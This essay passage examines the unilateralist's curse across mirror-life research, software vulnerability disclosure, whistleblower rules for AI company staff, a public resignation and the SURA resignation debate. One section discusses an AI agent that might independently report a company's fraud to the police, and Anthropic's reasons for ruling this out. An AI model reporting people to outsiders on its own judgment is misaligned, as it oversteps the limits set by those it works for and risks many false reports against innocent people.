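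The mirror-life scientists published after almost three years of consultation, much of it private. Bostrom and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that people who hold sensitive information start by sharing their data and reasoning with each other, and the mirror-life scientists did this on an unusually large scale.

### Trying to prove the warning wrong

The basic danger had long been public. In 1992 a team reported making the first mirror-image protein. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) says that chemists at Purdue University responded that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Synthetic biologists did not take the threat seriously, because a whole mirror microbe seemed remote.

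In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, recalled that everybody there thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present. The participants agreed with one another, so a rule requiring consensus would not have stopped them.

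Kevin Esvelt, who had criticised the publicity around horsepox, began studying the risk with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who could not reassure him either.

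Open Philanthropy then brought together researchers working on mirror cells with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists, as Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times. They started from the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human survival and spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason to reject it. The microbiologist Vaughn Cooper said, "We've all done our best to shoot it down. And we failed."

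Asking people to refute a claim is a better test than asking whether they agree with it. Suppose Esvelt's fear had a 20% chance of being right at the outset, and that if it was wrong, each specialist had a 30% chance of finding the mistake. If five specialists search independently and all fail, the probability that he is right rises to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7^5) = 60%.

With ten specialists it rises to 90%. This works only if the specialists know different things, so it mattered that the group included the immunologists missing from the 2019 meeting. Even so, they were all reasoning from the same literature about an organism that doesn't exist. According to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, participants at a UK government meeting in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless somebody created mirror life.

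The group also depended heavily on one funder. Open Philanthropy paid for Esvelt's research, convened the discussions, and sent a staff member with Relman to persuade Glass. People who rely on the same funder may adopt its mistakes. On the other hand, several of the people the group persuaded had a strong interest in rejecting its concerns. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared a grant to explore mirror life, gave up her work on mirror cells. Glass said he felt ill when he realised where twenty years of his own research might lead.

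### From private discussion to publication

The scientists could not refute the danger, but they still had to decide whether to publish. If mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, a warning would help researchers avoid making them, but an attacker would also learn from it what to make. The scientists gave their reasons for public release in their 299-page technical report.

The bioengineer Drew Endy, one of the 38, told Stanford (2024) that an attempt to build a mirror cell would cost about $500 million and that nobody had yet organised one. An attacker could therefore do little with the warning for years, whereas researchers could change their plans immediately. For the same reason, the long consultation did little harm, but the critics of the CDC in March 2020 could not have waited three years to publish.

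Before publication, the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, research funders, the United Nations and several governments. Glass said it was trying not to blindside anybody. Each briefing added people who could disclose the information early, so the group depended on all of them to wait.

None of the participants whom Ornes, Zimmer and Stanford interviewed cited the unilateralist's curse. Endy, who came closest, wanted scientists to speak up about ten years early, before one group or country "takes a unilateral run at it", and he expected "the unilateralists" to call the authors chicken. His unilateralists are people who might build a mirror cell. The group disclosed the danger to stop someone else from acting alone, whereas the 2016 paper mostly treats disclosure as the unilateral act.

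The method matches the 2016 paper's advice to share reasons, but no vote or veto appears in these accounts. Scientists who remained unconvinced could decline to sign, so the list of 38 names doesn't show how many of the people consulted disagreed.

### What critics said about mirror life

The critics mostly objected to the conclusion and its consequences for research, not to the private discussions. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would compete poorly with natural ones and probably wouldn't survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so early. He later told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted the discussion to continue.

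Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. The most practical dispute is over mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and mirror versions could make long-lasting drugs. Adamala would stop research there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to continue because he thinks a mirror ribosome is still a long way from a living cell. Other critics point out that some sugars already occur in both mirror forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and that immune systems can recognise both.

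By spring 2026 UNESCO had recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation had refused to fund research leading to their creation. These decisions restrict research in Zhu's field more than Ellington's doubts restrict anyone's work. If the warning exaggerates the danger, some medicines will never be developed, and that loss is much harder to notice than an escaped microbe.

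Some of the disagreement may come from different values rather than mistaken estimates. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, describes earlier disputes in which well-meaning, informed people could not agree because they valued risks and benefits differently. It proposes that a group discuss the risks and benefits before anyone performs a dangerous experiment. Such a group can correct an individual's factual errors, as the 2016 model assumes. But if its members disagree about how much risk a new drug is worth, averaging their views produces a compromise that nobody can say is closer to the truth.

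### When silence is not a veto

Security researchers have a way to consult software makers who may never agree to disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair the flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing details, so that users can install the repair.

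The maker can delay disclosure but cannot prevent it, so the arrangement falls between a duty to consult and a duty to defer. A maker who would rather not admit to a flaw gains nothing by ignoring the report, whereas under a unanimity rule it could keep the flaw secret permanently by doing so.

Project Zero justifies its deadline as a way to make companies repair flaws faster, and does not rely on the unilateralist's curse. In the 2016 model of the curse, the silence of others who have the same information suggests that they saw a reason not to publish it. This reasoning is weak for software flaws, because someone who knows of a flaw may be silent because they are using it to break into computers.

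AI strains the system because it can find flaws faster than people can repair them. In 2025 volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a widely used video library, publicly complained about having to deal with flaws that Google's AI had found. Suppose a small team can repair ten flaws a month and receives sixty reports on the same day. When the 90 days end, it will have repaired thirty, and publishing the other thirty will expose its users to attacks.

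Longer deadlines would help maintainers but leave users unaware of the danger for longer. If attackers have similar AI, they may find the same flaws in the meantime, so each extra month of secrecy protects users less than it used to. Finders could instead supply a tested fix with each report, or report the most dangerous flaws first. Both approaches reduce the work maintainers must do before the deadline without giving them a veto over disclosure.

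A deadline makes sense when somebody can use the time to remove the danger. A biologist with a pathogen design could not safely copy the 90-day deadline, because nobody could make everyone immune to the pathogen in that time. For mirror life, the useful work before publication was checking the argument and warning funders, and neither task had a natural end date.

### What AI company staff may report

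Employees face a harder version of the problem, because they may need agreement from the same group they want to criticise. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except their companies. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

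The signatories asked companies to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that once an adequate channel existed, employees should use it first. They wanted employees to be free to go to the public until then, while still protecting trade secrets. The letter does not mention the curse, but its proposal resembles a duty to consult a group that includes outsiders.

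Some companies changed their contracts that summer. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, into severance agreements. It said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns.

Besides contracts, internal review can limit what staff disclose. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff avoided projects if they expected the company's reviewers to block publication. A right to disclose findings would not help in those cases, because the research was never done. The employee also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

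California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

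A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and from August 2026 it also covers breaches of the AI Act. A US bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 proposed federal protection for AI staff who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. The proposed protection covered reports to regulators, to Congress or to people inside the company.

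| Arrangement | What staff may report | To whom | When they may tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter (a request to companies) | Risk-related concerns, including legal conduct | The board, regulators and an independent expert body | While no adequate channel exists |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate | Not covered |
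| EU directive | Breaches of the EU laws it covers | The employer or a public authority | If an earlier report brings no proper response in time, or if, for example, the public faces imminent danger |

None of these laws relies on the curse, but a confidential report to an official can reduce it. Suppose twenty employees have information that would be harmful to publish (V = −1), and each judges independently whether to publish it. If each may go public, somebody almost always does. If each may only tell one official, who is no better a judge than they are, the information becomes public 15.4% of the time. If publication would instead be beneficial (V = +1), the same arrangement makes the information public about 84% of the time. The official has the same role as the tallest person in the 2016 paper, who decides without being the most alarmed member of the group.

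Officials also have an advantage over the tallest employee because they do not depend on the company for a salary. This partly answers the objection about Daniel Ellsberg, whose secret was shared with the very people a leak would embarrass. Such independence would not have helped Ellsberg much, because the government was hiding its own failures.

### An AI that could report wrongdoing

AI systems may also have to decide whether to disclose information. For example, an AI agent working through a company's files might find evidence of fraud and be able to email the police. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be compatible with safety, once Claude has exhausted other options. For now, however, it wants Claude to basically rule this out.

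Anthropic gives three reasons for restricting outside disclosure by Claude: it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has not set up ways to support AI systems that report people on their own initiative. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for and refuse to take part. This is stricter about outside disclosure than the 2016 slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", because Claude has no vote on whether to disclose. It is looser about the work itself, which a human following the slogan would be expected to do.

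These reasons would apply even if only one AI held the information, so they do not depend on the curse. The number of conversations makes mistakes more serious, though. If a model saw a million conversations a day and wrongly concluded in one out of 100,000 that it had found a serious crime, it would make ten false reports daily. Consulting other copies of the same model would not help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

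The rule also applies when everyone else who knows about a crime is taking part in it, and an AI that notices may then be the only one with a reason to report it. Anthropic acknowledges that ruling out such reports can mean an AI falls short of what an exemplary professional would do.

### A resignation in public

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic doing pretraining research, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that the resignation drew more than 115 million views and that lawmakers called for regulation.

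SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon, because his job was to build models rather than assess their risks, and he addressed the public instead of an authority. He relied instead on having little left to lose. He had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation.

Coxon's central claim was that his colleagues, the people building AI, earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that they believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this above 10% within the next ten years, a longer period than Coxon's, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

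Someone who accepted the unilateralist's curse argument would have told Coxon to ask why so few colleagues had said this as loudly. Hubinger's answer suggests that many of them stayed silent for reasons other than thinking the danger was small. Possible reasons include loyalty, money and a belief that they could do more good inside the company, none of which is evidence that Coxon's estimate was too high.

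The curse gives outsiders a reason to discount a single warning from a large company somewhat, as a bidder discounts a high estimate. If a hundred employees judge a danger independently, the most worried of them will, on average, overestimate it by about two and a half times the typical error, and that person is also the most likely to resign in public. Outsiders therefore have reason to find out what the employees who stayed believe. Hubinger's reply was valuable because it came from one of them.

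### The dispute over SURA

After Coxon's resignation, people in AI safety argued about whether others should resign too. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander, a writer with a large following among rationalists, criticised a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies and countries worried about alignment must stop building advanced AI even if their rivals continue. The strategy also says worried employees should quit, even if they work on alignment or think their company is better than its competitors.

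Alexander prefers a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he wants the most careful companies to be ahead and to have people who understand the danger. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues that SURA gives up this fallback and may even make a pause less likely. His objection is about the effects of leaving and does not depend on the curse.

A calculation illustrates his fear. If worry among a company's staff follows a normal distribution and the most worried fifth resign, the average worry of those who remain falls by 0.35 standard deviations. The company then makes its next decision with a more optimistic staff. This shift comes entirely from resignations, so employees who speak out and stay, as Hubinger did, do not cause it.

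Mowshowitz replies that public resignations obviously work, and that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason. He agrees with Alexander that fallback plans matter, but tentatively expects reasonable versions of SURA to help with those too. Coxon's case supports his view that resignations work, in that they can draw attention. It is weaker evidence that they change policy, since a call for regulation is not yet a law.

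In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes SURA in terms of individuals, saying that an employee who thinks a company is recklessly building world-ending technology should quit and explain the danger to the media and governments. He thinks Alexander's fallback plan is close to that of people who openly want their own side to dominate, since both assume that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first. He would judge a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it, and in this case many groups could each trust themselves with dangerous AI.

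On this view the company is the unilateralist. It takes a risk on everyone's behalf because it trusts its own judgment more than other people's, and the employee who quits is trying to involve the people the company left out. By Armstrong's test of whether one decision is enough to cause the harm, building the system fits the curse much better than warning about it does. Publishing the company's methods would be different from giving a warning, because methods are instructions rather than an argument.

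*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) is less about individuals. Geoffrey Irving defends a company that pauses conditionally, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody else joins. Staff would not have to leave, and an employee could campaign for the plan from inside, but Irving's argument does not settle what that employee should do if the company refuses.

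It is also unclear which group a cautious employee should defer to. Alexander thinks that rationalists and effective altruists have reached a consensus in favour of SURA. If he is right, an employee who follows the community will resign and speak, while one who follows colleagues at the company may do neither. The 2016 paper left the choice of voters open, and here what the employee should do depends almost entirely on that choice. Alexander was the dissenter in this debate. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Ben Pace (2026) found his position distasteful but did not want to win by the number of people criticising Alexander. Pace had also worried about enforcing conformity after LessWrong's button exercise in 2019.

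Replying to Buterin, Alexander compared SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. Pace responded by imagining a company that works on AI safety and then decides to build a doomsday device, reasoning that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's, and asked whether an employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies. The analogies differ on whether the careful company protects the public or adds to the danger, but both are about leaving. A soldier can criticise a war without deserting, and an employee who agrees with Alexander about staying still has to decide whether to speak out.

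Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, suggests a way to combine consultation with the freedom to act alone. Halberstadt argues that leaving an alignment job achieves little by itself, because an equally skilled engineer who cares less about the danger will take it. Resignations carry more weight when employees coordinate them with colleagues, and Halberstadt recommends that employees state publicly, before they take the job, what would make them leave. This consultation gives colleagues time to dispute those conditions, but no power to stop anyone from acting on them.
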